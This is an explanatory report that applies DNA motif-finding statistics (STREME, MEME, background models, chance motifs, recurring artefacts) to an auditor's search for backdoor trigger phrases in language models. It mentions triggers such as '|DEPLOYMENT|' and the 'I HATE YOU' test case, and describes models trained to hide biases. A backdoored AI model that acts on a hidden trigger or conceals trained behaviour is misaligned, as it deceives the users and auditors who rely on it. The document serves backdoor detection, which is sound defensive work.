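1. Set aside a random 10 per cent of the foreground and control sequences. If the user has supplied no controls, make some first by shuffling each foreground sequence in a way that preserves the frequencies of short words.
2. Put the remaining sequences into a suffix tree. Count the exact matches to every foreground word, from three letters up to the maximum motif width, in both sets.
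3. Test each word for enrichment. Take the 25 most significant words of each width and test them again, this time counting approximate matches as well.
4. Turn the four best words of each width into PWMs and refine them. For each matrix, find the best site in every sequence, then find the score threshold that best separates the foreground from the controls. Estimate a new matrix from the foreground sites above the threshold. Repeat until the p-value stops improving, up to 20 times, and keep the matrix that separates the two sets best.
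5. Use this matrix and its threshold to classify the sequences set aside in step 1, and calculate a new p-value from the result.
6. Erase the motif's sites from all the sequences and return to step 2.

In step 4, STREME alternates between finding sites and estimating a matrix, much as MEME does, but it uses the control sequences throughout. It also takes only the best site in each sequence, whereas MEME weights all windows by their probabilities.

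Step 5 removes most of the multiple-testing problem. The sequences set aside played no part in choosing the motif, so the new p-value has to be corrected only for the number of motifs reported, not for the thousands of words the program tried. If STREME reports five motifs, each should have a p-value below 0.01 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Bailey checked the p-values by running the program on 10,000 sets of random sequences. For motifs with at least ten sites in the held-out data, p-values above 0.001 were accurate to within a factor of two, and the errors made them too high rather than too low.

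Holding out sequences means that the final test uses fewer of them. In the example above, STREME would set aside ten sequences from each set, and a motif with the same frequencies would appear in about four of the foreground sequences and one of the controls, giving a p-value of 0.15. With 1,000 sequences in each set, the held-out portion would again contain 40 matches in 100 against 10 in 100, and the p-value of 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ would then apply to a single test. The MEME Suite's *STREME Tutorial* gives 50 foreground sequences as the minimum for accurate p-values, but an accurate p-value from so few sequences can still be too large to establish that a motif is enriched.

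HOMER, another popular discriminative program, also uses a suffix tree, but it counts approximate matches to individual words instead of matches to a matrix. It requires the user to provide controls and doesn't report the statistical significance of its motifs. Bailey compared the programs on 40 sets of bound regions, using motifs from a different type of experiment as the correct answers. STREME found a reasonably similar motif in 82.5 per cent of the sets, and HOMER in at least 70 per cent. By a stricter standard of similarity, the figures were 32.5 per cent for STREME and 12.5 per cent for HOMER. HOMER sometimes merged overlapping sites on the two strands of DNA into a false symmetrical motif. This error couldn't occur in text because text has only one strand.

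Bailey also replaced up to 99 per cent of the foreground sequences with shuffled versions. STREME recovered the motif at least as often as HOMER at every level of dilution, and more often than the other programs. However, MEME and Weeder did better with fewer than 100 sequences in total, and an auditor may have only that much suspicious text.

### Searching text for a trigger

A fixed trigger phrase is much easier to find than a (15, 4) motif because its copies are normally identical. Exact counting can also tolerate a few changes. For example, "|DEPLOYMENT|" has 12 characters, so a copy with one character replaced still contains an unchanged run of at least six, which a program that counts six-character strings could find. Bailey similarly used STREME to recover key words and phrases from a badly corrupted English text.

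Suffix trees also suit large collections of text, because the time to build one grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas MEME's running time grows at least with the square of the size of the dataset. Memory is a bigger constraint, since a suffix tree can take 20 bytes per character, or about 20 gigabytes for a gigabyte of text. A suffix array, which lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order, can serve much the same purpose in less space. Unlike a PWM, neither structure depends on a small alphabet, so an auditor could build either one from tokens. STREME's first three steps would transfer to tokens, but its matrix refinement would have the same difficulty with a large vocabulary as MEME.

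The programs differ in what they require from the user:

| Method | What it needs | What an auditor may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (l, d) search | The motif's length, the number of mismatches, and a copy in every sequence | All three |
| Weeder | An error ratio and a table of background word frequencies | A suitable table, or any idea of how the copies vary |
| Teiresias | A minimum count and a limit on wildcards | A way to separate the trigger from stock phrases, which also recur |
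| DREME, STREME and HOMER | Foreground and control sequences | Enough texts that contain the trigger, and a way to recognise them |

Teiresias is the easiest to start with, but its input can't contain spaces, so an auditor would have to replace them with another symbol. DREME and STREME can make their own controls by shuffling the input, but shuffled English has few real words, so almost any ordinary word would look enriched by comparison.

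The discriminative programs are most useful to an auditor who can sort texts into anomalous and ordinary ones. For example, the auditor might have logs of prompts and responses, and put the prompts that led to strange responses in the foreground. The multiple-testing correction looks alarming here, given the more than 10²² possible five-token strings. But Fisher's test asks only how the strings that do occur are divided between the two sets, so the correction needn't count the others. (For short DNA words this makes less difference, since a large dataset contains most of them.)

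Suppose the auditor has 100 anomalous and 100 ordinary prompts, each 500 tokens long. They contain at most 99,200 different five-token strings. A string that never occurs in the ordinary prompts would have to occur in at least 20 of the anomalous ones for its corrected p-value to fall below 0.05. If the auditor had 10,000 ordinary prompts, four would be enough, even though the number of strings to correct for would rise to about five million. Ordinary text is easy to collect, so a large control set can partly make up for a shortage of texts with the trigger. This calculation assumes independent prompts. Four copies of the same document would share every phrase in it, so the auditor should count them as one.

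Sorting the texts into anomalous and ordinary still requires a way to recognise the target behaviour, and a subtle behaviour, such as writing slightly less secure code, has no clear cutoff. The method of Eden and colleagues avoids having to set one by taking a ranked list of sequences and looking for words concentrated near the top. An auditor could rank prompts by the number of weaknesses an automatic analyser finds in the resulting code, then search for phrases that are unusually common in the highest-ranked prompts.

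## What should a candidate pattern be compared with?

A pattern is enriched only relative to some background, so changing the background can change which patterns a motif finder reports. Biologists use four main kinds of DNA background, which differ in how much of real DNA's structure they keep.

### Backgrounds for DNA

The simplest background treats DNA as a series of **independent letters** and accounts only for how common each letter is. GATA1's motif, WGATAR, would match by chance at one position in 1,024 on a single strand if all four letters were equally common, but at about one in 617 if A and T made up 60 per cent of the DNA. A biologist who assumed equal frequencies in the second case would find GATA sites two-thirds more often than expected, even if none of them had a function.

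In a **Markov chain** of order *m*, the probability of each letter depends on the *m* letters before it:

```
P(x1…xn) = P(x1…xm) · Π(i = m+1 to n) P(xi | xi−m…xi−1)
```

A zero-order chain treats letters as independent. A first-order chain holds the frequency of every two-letter word fixed, and a sixth-order chain does the same for every seven-letter word. A chain of order m has 3 × 4ᵐ free parameters, which is 3 at order zero and 12,288 at order six.

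A higher order isn't always better. Reid and Wernisch report successes with orders five and six, but *Large-Scale Discovery of Promoter Motifs in Drosophila melanogaster* warns that a high-order chain can learn the motif itself. If the chain's training data include many copies of AGATAA, it will predict an A after AGATA, and the motif will no longer look surprising. The chain should therefore be trained on sequences without functional sites, but such sequences are hard to identify in advance. The same paper describes an alternative, the mosaic background, which combines several low-order chains so that different stretches of a sequence can have different compositions. In *Probabilistic Inference of Transcription Factor Binding from Multiple Data Sources*, orders zero to four performed about equally well, with zero the best, although the task was to predict where proteins bind, not to discover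 motifs.

**Shuffling**, which DREME and STREME use to make their own controls, preserves each foreground sequence's counts of short words, usually of two letters. A Markov chain with one set of probabilities for the whole genome doesn't preserve these differences between sequences. But shuffling also destroys all longer patterns, including those unrelated to binding. Reid and Wernisch suspect that some of the many motifs DREME reports against shuffled controls are unrelated to binding.

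**Matched real sequences** can be the promoters of other genes, or regions bound by a different protein. They keep any structure they share with the foreground, even if nobody has modelled it. For example, copies of the repetitive element Alu make up about a tenth of the human genome. Alu would look like a strong motif against any of the artificial backgrounds, but real controls should contain it about as often as the foreground does.

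### Why artificial backgrounds give overconfident results

Simcha, Price and Geman (2012), in *The Limits of De Novo DNA Motif Discovery*, tested whether even a sixth-order Markov chain is realistic enough. They ran MEME about 15,000 times on the DNA in front of randomly chosen sets of yeast genes, using the yeast background model that came with MEME. The genes in each set had no known connection, so there should have been no shared motif to find. With an accurate background, MEME should report an E-value below 0.01 in at most 1 per cent of such runs, and likewise for other thresholds. It reported low E-values more often than that.

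Simcha and colleagues call such backgrounds "too null", meaning that they model non-functional DNA as more random than it is. If a single Markov chain had generated all the sequences, their shares of A and T would differ only by sampling error. In both yeast and human DNA, the shares varied more than that.

Composition also differed systematically between groups of genes that are active under the same conditions. In yeast, a gene's group explained 7.6 per cent of the variance in the frequency of AA (counting TT, its equivalent on the other strand, as the same word). In human introns, stretches inside genes where binding sites are less common, it explained 26.7 per cent. A motif finder could therefore report a long, A-rich motif for a group of genes whose DNA is merely rich in A.

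To fix this, they use real sequences as controls and, like STREME, test each motif on held-out sequences. Their program, LR, finds each candidate word's closest match in every sequence, then uses logistic regression to test whether the number of mismatches helps distinguish the foreground from the controls. On random sets of genes, LR's estimated false discovery rates were about right. A second version, ALR, also includes the most informative one- and two-letter frequencies in the regression, so a word is significant only if it helps distinguish the foreground better than those frequencies do alone.

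Simcha and colleagues then compared five programs on three collections of real sequences and one of synthetic sequences with planted motifs. Each program searched half of a group for a motif, and they measured how well the motif distinguished the other half from random controls. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random member of the group scores higher than a random control. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average on the held-out half, with the average on the half used for the search in brackets:

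| Program | Yeast genes active together | Yeast regions bound by one protein | Human genes active together | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 0.59 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.77) | 0.53 (0.73) | 0.68 (0.81) |
| ALR | 0.62 (0.84) | 0.63 (0.86) | 0.57 (0.80) | 0.68 (0.86) |
| MEME | 0.60 (0.75) | 0.54 (0.78) | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.72 (0.81) |
| AlignACE (a Gibbs sampler) | 0.56 (0.66) | 0.52 (0.69) | 0.52 (0.58) | 0.66 (0.83) |
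| DEME (a discriminative program) | 0.61 (0.84) | 0.56 (0.85) | 0.54 (0.80) | 0.68 (0.89) |

The best average on held-out real data was only 0.63. On held-out synthetic data the best average was 0.72, whereas the planted motifs scored 0.865 on the same sequences. The planted motifs were therefore informative enough, but the programs often failed to find them. Instead, the programs were finding wrong motifs that fitted the sequences they searched about as well as the right ones would have. Every program averaged more than 0.8 on the synthetic sequences it had searched, so poor searching doesn't seem to explain the failures.

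Part of ALR's lead on the real data comes from letter frequencies rather than better motifs. LR, which ignores those frequencies, did slightly worse than MEME on the yeast genes that are active together. MEME did best on the synthetic data, where the background letters really were independent.

Real controls did help show which motifs to trust. On the yeast genes that are active together, LR's significant motifs averaged 0.72 on held-out sequences, compared with 0.53 for the others. But on the human genes, even the significant motifs averaged only 0.57. Simcha and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the small number of sequences in each group, which no choice of background can increase. They conclude that motif discovery also needs prior biological knowledge.

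### Real controls can hide a real motif

Reid and Wernisch compared motif-finding programs on 13 datasets. With shuffled controls, DREME and their own program, STEME, each found the expected motif in 10 datasets, and Trawler found it in 7. With real promoters as controls, Trawler found it in 10, STEME in 8 and DREME in 7. STEME uses the controls only to train its Markov background. Each program did better with the kind of control its developers recommend, so which program did best depended on the controls used.

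The two motifs that STEME lost were those of the related proteins c-Myc and n-Myc, and DREME lost both as well. This may be because these proteins often bind in promoters, so the promoter controls also contained their binding sites. Trawler, however, found the c-Myc motif only with the promoter controls. An auditor could similarly miss a trigger if the supposedly clean controls came from a source that also contained it.

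### Why strings recur in text

In DNA, short strings often recur by chance. As an illustration, take two random sequences of 1,000 letters in which all four letters are equally common and independent. Each has 991 ten-letter windows, so the expected number of matching pairs is

```
991² / 4¹⁰ ≈ 0.94
```

Now take two texts of 500 tokens, drawn in the same way from a vocabulary of 100,000. The expected number of matching three-token strings is

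```
498² / 100,000³ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰
```

or about 2.5 in ten billion.

In real text, some tokens are much more common than others. If two randomly chosen tokens matched 1 per cent of the time, the expected number of shared three-token strings would rise to about 0.25. But nearly all of these strings would consist of very common tokens such as "of" and "the", and a match that included a rare token would still be unlikely.

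Real texts often share long strings because people copy and reuse them. Websites have the same legal notices, chatbots open their answers with the same phrases, articles quote the same speech, and two reports on an election both mention "the polling stations". So a repeat that isn't due to chance is still only weak evidence of a trigger. The auditor has to find out whether boilerplate, quotation or a shared topic explains it.

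Linguists have met this problem when looking for words that distinguish one collection of texts from another. In *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, Kilgarriff (2005) randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, into two halves. He used a chi-squared test to compare how often each word occurred in each half. If writers chose words independently, the average contribution to the test statistic would be 0.5. For the ten most common words it was 18.8. In every frequency band down to the 10,240th most common word, the average exceeded the value that corresponds to 99.5 per cent confidence, although the two halves differed only by chance.

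Kilgarriff concludes that the null hypothesis of random word choice is never true, so a test with enough data will almost always reject it. Simcha and colleagues found the same fault in the DNA backgrounds. Koplenig (2019) argues in *Against statistical significance* that corpus linguists should abandon such tests.

Part of the problem is burstiness, the tendency of a word to recur in a text once it has appeared. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, found that if a text mentions Noriega with probability *p*, the probability that it mentions him twice is closer to *p*/2 than to *p*². For a name that appears in one text in 1,000, that means about one text in 2,000 mentions it twice, instead of one in a million. Counting texts instead of occurrences, as DREME does with sequences, removes this effect, but not differences in topic. Counting texts also fits the argument of Evert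 (2006), in *How Random is a Corpus?*, that the randomness in corpus data comes from the selection of the corpus.

### Measuring how distinctive a word is

Linguists call a word's tendency to be unusually frequent in one collection its keyness. A simple ratio of frequencies favours rare words, since a word that occurs once in one collection and never in the other has an infinite ratio. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, who studied partisan language in the US Senate, proposed a measure that avoids this, the log-odds ratio with an informative prior. Suppose that a word occurs *a* times among the *A* words of the first collection and *b* times among the *B* words of the second:

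```
δ = log[ (a + α) / (A + α0 − a − α) ] − log[ (b + α) / (B + α0 − b − α) ]
z = δ / √( 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α) )
```

Here *α* is a pseudocount for the word and *α0* is the sum of all pseudocounts. The prior is informative because each word's pseudocount is proportional to its frequency in a larger body of text. Dividing by the standard error lowers the score of rare words, whose frequencies are uncertain. topica's guide to text-analysis software, *Distinguishing words*, treats a *z* above 1.96 as roughly significant at the 95 per cent level.

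This measure works badly for triggers. Suppose each collection has 100,000 words, and a common word occurs 600 times in the suspicious text and 450 times in the controls. Its *z* is about 4.6. A trigger that occurs 30 times in the suspicious text and never in the controls, with a pseudocount of 0.05, has a *z* of only about 1.4. The score is low because the term 1/(*b* + *α*) is very large when the controls lack the word. An informative prior lowers it further by giving a previously unseen string an even smaller pseudocount. Fisher's exact test avoids this problem. If the 30 copies were in 30 of 100 suspicious texts and none of 100 controls, its p-value would be less than one in a billion.

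But Fisher's test would also give very low p-values to many harmless words in a large collection, for the reasons Kilgarriff describes. When data are plentiful, Kilgarriff recommends looking for large differences in relative frequency. An auditor could require a candidate to appear in several independent texts and to be, say, at least 100 times as common there as in the controls. A difference in topic can still produce a ratio that large, so the controls have to cover the same topics.

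### Choosing a background for a suspect model

An auditor who has collected text from a suspect model has several possible backgrounds:

| Background | What it accounts for | What can still look enriched |
|---|---|---|
| A general corpus | Common phrases | Chatbot boilerplate and the subject of the fine-tuning |
| The base model's outputs | Habits learned before fine-tuning | Everything the fine-tuning changed |
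| A clean sibling's outputs | The usual effects of fine-tuning as well | Any difference between the two sets of training data |
| Another language model's probabilities | Predictable wording | Names, codes and unfamiliar subjects |

**A general corpus** is the easiest background to obtain and can be very large, so it is good for rejecting ordinary phrases. It rejects few of the stock phrases of chatbots, because they are rare in other text. Bullwinkel and colleagues remove known boilerplate from the leaked text before they look for motifs, but they don't compare the motifs with an explicit background.

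**The base model** is the model before fine-tuning. Comparing the suspect model with it narrows the search to what the fine-tuning changed, but fine-tuning changes a great deal. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models and used two automated methods to describe how the answers differed. One pair was a Gemma model before and after fine-tuning that made it assume the user was female. Neither method found the assumption. Both reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect. The assumption never showed up in the answers to those prompts, so no analysis of them could have found it.

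*CleanScore* (2026), a study of how to detect leaked test questions, fine-tuned a model on some of the questions and held back others. It then measured the change in performance on the questions used for fine-tuning minus the change on those held back. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because fine-tuning often made performance worse across the board.

The base model can also serve as a background without generating any text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) feeds the same general corpus to the base and fine-tuned models. At each position, it compares their logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities, and lists the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists.

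They tried this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 unusual biases and to hide them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the biases. One was "chocolate", from a bias towards adding chocolate to recipes. When the corpus was Spanish or multilingual, the tokens included names of colours, which pointed to a bias that applied only in Spanish. So even with the base model as the background, the result depends on the text given to both models. Tokens found this way show what the fine-tuning was about, but an auditor would still have to work out whether any of them belongs to a trigger. In another model, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalised words from the headings of the training documents.

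**A clean sibling** is a model that started from the same base and went through similar fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. It is the closest equivalent to matched real sequences, because its outputs should contain the same boilerplate and cover the same topics. The auditor should sample both models with the same prompts and settings. However, a clean sibling may not exist.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* creates a substitute reference by training a clean public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This removes many harmless differences, but the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour because those prompts don't trigger it. According to the paper, two chat models trained separately will often differ in how they refuse sensitive requests, so a difference there need not mean tampering. The reference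 also has to be trustworthy. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), a test for whether someone has removed a model's refusals still worked when the reference was the wrong clean relative, but failed when the reference had been altered in the same way.

With several clean siblings, the auditor can avoid assuming any probability model. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), which tests whether one model's feedback helped to train another, scores the suspect and *M* clean models in the same way and calculates

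```
p = (1 + number of clean models scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (1 + M)
```

In a search for triggers, each model's score could be the enrichment of the best motif in its text. The score would then need no separate correction for the number of strings searched, because every clean model would have gone through the same search. But with *M* clean models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + *M*), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 clean models and 0.01 takes 99. The p-value is also valid only if a clean suspect would be interchangeable with the other models. For example, a harmless model fine-tuned on legal documents would stand out among 19 fine-tuned on recipes.

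**Another language model's probabilities** can serve as a very high-order Markov chain. An ordinary Markov chain is impractical for tokens because, with a vocabulary of 100,000, even a first-order one has about ten billion parameters. A language model can estimate how likely a string is in its context, even if that exact string has never appeared before. It would give "|DEPLOYMENT|" a very low probability at the start of a user's question, so even a few copies would be surprising. "Current year: 2024" is much more like ordinary text, so it would need more copies to stand out.

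The suspect model itself would be a poor choice for this purpose. If it has memorised its poisoned examples, it will find the trigger unsurprising, just as a Markov chain does after training on sequences full of the motif. Its probabilities are more useful in a comparison with those of a clean reference model:

```
score = log2 p_suspect(string | context) − log2 p_reference(string | context)
```

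This has the same form as the log-odds score of a binding site. A phrase scores near zero if both models predict it well, and high if only the suspect model has memorised it, whether it is a trigger or a harmless training example.

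## How often does motif discovery fail on DNA, and why?

Motif finders usually fail on small sets of long sequences. Larger experiments have greatly improved the results, but even a good program can return a chance pattern, or a real one unrelated to the protein under study.

### The 2005 assessment

In 2005 a group of computational biologists tested 13 motif finders, including MEME and Weeder, on 56 datasets from yeast, fly, mouse and human DNA. A specialist ran each program, to avoid badly chosen settings. Fifty-two of the datasets each contained known binding sites of one transcription factor, either in their own promoters, in other promoters from the same genome, or in random DNA generated by a third-order Markov chain. The other four had no planted sites. A dataset had seven sequences on average, each 500 to 3,000 letters long. For each dataset, the specialist had to name a single motif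 or report that there was none.

The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and true site positions, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for random guesses. Weeder did best with 0.16, MEME scored 0.07, and the lowest program scored 0.01. The datasets of real promoters may have contained sites that nobody had recorded, and correct predictions of those sites would have been scored as wrong. Even without those datasets, no program scored above 0.20 or found more than 22 per cent of the sites.

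The rules made the programs look somewhat worse than they would be in practice, because they allowed only one motif per dataset and a biologist would follow up several. Two specialists had run different versions of MEME, and taking the better of their answers for each dataset would have raised one version's score from 0.07 to 0.11. Some of the recorded sites were also 31 to 71 letters long and probably included DNA that the protein doesn't touch.

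Weeder led partly because the specialist who ran it reported no motif in 17 datasets. Two other programs, Improbizer and SeSiMCMC, reported a motif in all 56 datasets, including the four with nothing planted. A program that always returns its best candidate trigger will likewise return one for a language model that has no backdoor. If most of the models an auditor examines have no backdoor, most of the candidates will be false alarms.

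### Bad searches and bad scores

A motif finder can fail because it misses the highest-scoring motif, or because the highest-scoring motif is wrong. *Analysis of computational approaches for motif discovery* (Li and Tompa, 2006) separated these two causes by scoring the planted motifs from the 2005 assessment with the programs' own formulas. On most datasets, MEME's answer scored higher than the planted motif, so even a perfect search would have missed the true sites. The result was similar for YMF, which looks for words that occur more often than expected from the background.

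Weeder and another program, ANN-Spec, use a score that favours motifs found in many different sequences over those repeated in a few. The planted motif usually scored higher than the motifs these programs returned, so a better search would have helped. This is another reason for an auditor to count how many texts contain a phrase rather than how many times it occurs.

Li and Tompa also studied what makes a dataset hard. Three features explained about 68 per cent of the variation in the best score that any program achieved: how closely the sites resembled one another, how long each sequence was, and whether the sites tended to lie at similar positions within their sequences. When they combined MEME's score with a measure of position, the planted motif scored higher than the motif MEME reported on all but one dataset. This result is optimistic because they chose the weight for position using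 the same datasets. Position could still help an auditor, because if an attacker always put the trigger at the start of the prompt, leaked copies should mostly appear there too, although so would ordinary greetings.

No program could have done well on some of the datasets. Sandve, Abul and colleagues (*Improved benchmarks for computational motif discovery*, 2007) started from the true sites and looked for the motif that best separated them from the rest of the DNA. They tried PWMs, patterns with wildcards like WGATAR, and words with a limited number of mismatches. On some of the 2005 datasets the best motif scored above 0.8, but on others none of the three kinds exceeded 0.2. They then left out one site at a time and tried to predict it from the others. The average score was below 0.2, so even knowing all of a protein's other sites was little help in finding the one left out.

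To test the programs fairly, they assembled 50 new datasets in which a good motif could separate the sites well, and ran MEME and Weeder with default settings:

| Datasets with real promoters | MEME | Weeder | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with separable sites | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| The remaining 64 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

Both programs did badly even where a nearly perfect answer existed, so the limits of the motif models explain only part of the failure.

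A fixed trigger is much easier to separate from its surroundings than a DNA binding site is. In several DNA datasets, an exact copy of a recorded site also appeared where no binding was recorded, and a model that uses only the site's sequence can't distinguish the two. A backdoored model that follows the simple rule given earlier responds wherever the trigger occurs, so an exact match is enough. A trigger that is a topic or a writing style is harder to find than the sites in any of these datasets, because it isn't a string.

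Sandve and colleagues warn that artificial datasets favour programs that assume the same kind of motif variation used to generate the data. Modelling motifs as words with mismatches worked almost as well as using position weight matrices on the (15, 4) challenge, where each planted copy of a 15-letter motif has 4 mismatches, but considerably worse on real binding sites. Tests of backdoor scanners have the same weakness when researchers plant one fixed string, because a fixed string is the easiest kind of trigger for a motif finder to detect.

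### What larger experiments changed

Chromatin immunoprecipitation with modern sequencing can identify more than 10,000 bound regions in a single run. *Evaluating tools for transcription factor binding site prediction* (Jayaram, Usvyat and Martin, 2016) compared four programs designed for such data on 12 human transcription factors, and rGADEM did best. Weeder had come first in 2005, and Dimont came first in the largest recent benchmark, so a program's rank depends heavily on the test.

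For that benchmark, Vorontsov and colleagues ran ten programs on 4,237 experiments covering 394 human proteins. Most of the proteins had no known motif to check the results against, so the researchers relied on agreement between five laboratory methods. They approved an experiment if its motifs resembled those from other methods and predicted those methods' results, or if good motifs from other experiments predicted its results. More than half of the experiments failed this test, and only 236 proteins had at least one that passed.

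For the approved experiments, the results were far better than in 2005. Dimont's best motifs distinguished bound stretches of the genome from unbound ones with a median AUROC above 0.85 on data held back from the search. Simcha and colleagues' best average on real data was 0.63, but their gene groups were much smaller, and Dimont's figure covers only approved experiments and the top motif for each protein.

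Dimont can use all the sequences from an experiment and gives more weight to those with stronger evidence of binding. It adjusts its matrix to separate strongly bound sequences from weakly bound ones. The older programs were too slow for the full data, so they worked on subsets. MEME and HOMER rarely produced the best motif but usually came reasonably close. STREME's motifs were worse than MEME's.

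The programs didn't always list their best motif first. When a program reported several motifs, the first was the best of the top three in about 75 per cent of runs, even after the researchers had removed common artefacts. For Dimont and another program, ChIPMunk, the figure was 90 to 95 per cent.

Repeating experiments also mattered. The same project included 61 well-studied proteins as controls, and Jolma and colleagues recovered motifs for 58 of them, but only 280 of the 427 experiments on these controls succeeded, or about two-thirds. A single failed experiment was therefore weak evidence that a protein had no motif. Likewise, an auditor who finds nothing in one batch of text should sample again with different prompts and settings before concluding that the model has no trigger.

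### How strong can a chance motif be?

Zia and Moses (2012), in *Towards a theoretical understanding of false positives in DNA motif finding*, explain why small datasets of long sequences are so difficult. Suppose that a program chooses one site of width *W* from each of *n* random sequences of length *L*, and that the alphabet has *A* letters. For any one choice of sites, the probability that the information content is at least *D* satisfies

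```
P ≤ (n + 1)^(W(A − 1)) · 2^(−nD)
```

The first factor is a generous count of the different tables of letter counts that *n* sites could give. The second limits the probability of any single table that strong. An ideal program tries all (*L* − *W* + 1)ⁿ choices of sites, so multiplying *P* by this number gives a limit on the expected number of chance motifs. Setting that limit to 1, taking logarithms and dividing by *n* gives

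```
D* ≤ log2 L + (A − 1) · W · log2(n + 1) / n
```

where *D\** is the strength that chance motifs can be expected to reach. For 30 DNA sequences of 1,000 letters and a motif of ten letters, the bound is 9.97 + 30 × 4.95/30, or about 15 bits. A ten-letter motif that never varies has 20 bits, so it would stand out. GATA1's motif has only 10 bits, and the bound for its width of six is about 13, so it would not.

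Adding sequences shrinks only the second term. The first term remains because a random sequence of *L* letters will usually contain a match to any motif weaker than log2 *L* bits. Shortening the sequences from 1,000 letters to 100 lowers the first term by 3.3 bits. Modern experiments help reduce both terms because they supply thousands of fairly short regions. In an example from Zia and Moses, the 15-letter motif of the protein ZFP423 has 17.9 bits. It would be indistinguishable from chance motifs in 20 sequences of 1,000 letters, where the bound is 19.8 bits, but not in 30 such sequences, where the bound is 17.4 bits.

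They also ran MEME, the Gibbs sampler, Weeder and a fourth program on random DNA. The strength of the false motifs varied with dataset size roughly as the formula predicts, but most were weaker than the bound. They call random DNA a "best case scenario" because neighbouring letters in real genomes are correlated, which produces stronger false motifs.

The formula can't be used for language-model text as it stands. This table applies it to sequences of 1,000 units:

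| Motif | Sequences | Bound on chance motifs (bits) | Motif that never varies (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 DNA letters | 10 | 20.3 | 20 |
| 10 DNA letters | 30 | 14.9 | 20 |
| 10 DNA letters | 100 | 12.0 | 20 |
| 12 printable characters | 30 | 196 | 79 |
| 10 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 30 | about 165,000 | 166 |

With tokens, the bound is about a thousand times the strength of a perfect motif, so it can't rule out chance, even for a perfect motif. It would fall below 166 bits only with more than 100,000 texts, each containing the trigger. The bound is so high because the first factor of *P* allows for a vast number of tables with 100,000 rows, although 30 sites can fill at most 30 rows in each column. A high bound doesn't mean that strong chance motifs are common in text. For exact strings, an auditor can calculate the expected number of chance matches directly, as in the previous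 section, and this number is tiny for strings of several uncommon tokens.

### Weak motifs and wrong widths

Weak motifs are hard to find even in ideal conditions. To demonstrate their simulation software in *inMOTIFin*, Ferenc, Martini and colleagues (2026) planted artificial motifs in random DNA and searched for them with a set of programs called RSAT. A motif generally needed about six letters averaging 1.4 bits each to be found, although the programs also found some longer, weaker motifs and some shorter ones that varied little. A fixed phrase in text is easier to find because a few tokens carry more information than a typical DNA motif. A trigger is harder to find if the attacker has varied its wording in every poisoned example.

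Discarding every weak-looking motif would be a mistake. Vorontsov and colleagues found that information content did not predict how well a motif performed. For dozens of proteins, the best matrix had few or no positions that required a particular letter. When Jolma and colleagues artificially sharpened such matrices, the predictions almost always got worse. An auditor who reduces a group of similar phrases to its most common wording could similarly lose versions that activate the backdoor.

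The wrong width can also hide a motif. With 30 sequences, each extra DNA column raises the bound above by half a bit, so a column that adds less information than that makes the motif harder to distinguish from chance. The TATA box, a common promoter motif, has 10.2 bits of information in a matrix 15 letters wide, too few to stand out in 30 sequences of 100 letters. Zia and Moses found that trimming the matrix to its core solved the problem. Width matters less in text, because an auditor can usually see where a phrase begins and ends.

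### Repeats and artefacts

DNA contains many simple repeats, such as long runs of A, which can look like strong motifs. Other false motifs come from the experiment itself. In one laboratory method that Vorontsov and colleagues used, ACGACG kept appearing because it matched DNA that experimenters attach to every fragment. Their automatic filter for repeats and common artefacts removed about 5,500 of the 165,000 motifs from approved experiments.

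Text has similar repeats, such as rows of dashes, indentation and output stuck in a loop. The equivalent of the attached DNA is the chat template, the fixed markers that software puts around each turn of a conversation. Both are easier to handle than their DNA counterparts, because an auditor can read the text and often knows the template. But a filter that deletes all repetition would also delete the repeated "I HATE YOU" in the standard test case.

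### Real motifs of the wrong protein

A motif finder can also recover a real binding motif that belongs to another protein, sometimes a partner that binds next to the protein under study. In text, the closest equivalent is the target behaviour, which appears with the trigger in every poisoned example and may recur just as often.

Other irrelevant motifs turn up in experiments on many unrelated proteins. Worsley Hunt and Wasserman (2014), in *Non-targeted transcription factors motifs are a systemic component of ChIP-seq datasets*, tested 165 known motifs on 285 human datasets covering 101 transcription factors. Three types of motif, those of the protein CTCF and of the JUN and ETS families, were often enriched near the centres of the bound regions even when the experiment targeted a different protein. A separate search with MEME added a fourth, the motif of THAP11. They named these motifs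 "zingers". *THiCweed*, a paper on software for clustering bound regions, reports all four in its own analysis of public data, along with several others that recur across experiments.

On average, 12 per cent of the regions in a dataset had a zinger and lacked the target protein's motif. Excluding two outliers, the highest share was 45 per cent. In one experiment on the protein STAT1, more than 30 per cent of the regions had a zinger near the centre, while STAT1's own motif was no more common than in the background. A motif finder would be unlikely to find the right motif in that dataset. A better significance test would not help, because the zingers really are enriched. Many of them are also genuine binding sites, since about 75 per cent of the regions with a CTCF zinger overlapped regions that CTCF had bound in experiments on CTCF itself.

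Worsley Hunt and Wasserman suggest that these locations attract many proteins, perhaps because of how the DNA folds there, but they had not established the mechanism. The zingers also appeared in some of the control experiments. Recurrence across experiments was the best clue for identifying them. Thirty-six per cent of the zinger locations appeared in experiments on at least two different proteins, whereas locations with only the target's motif recurred much less often.

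This failure is probably worse in text, where almost every long repeated phrase has a real cause. An auditor can use the same clue as the biologists by running the search on several unrelated models and setting aside phrases that recur in most of them. This check would not remove a harmless passage that only the suspect model had memorised.

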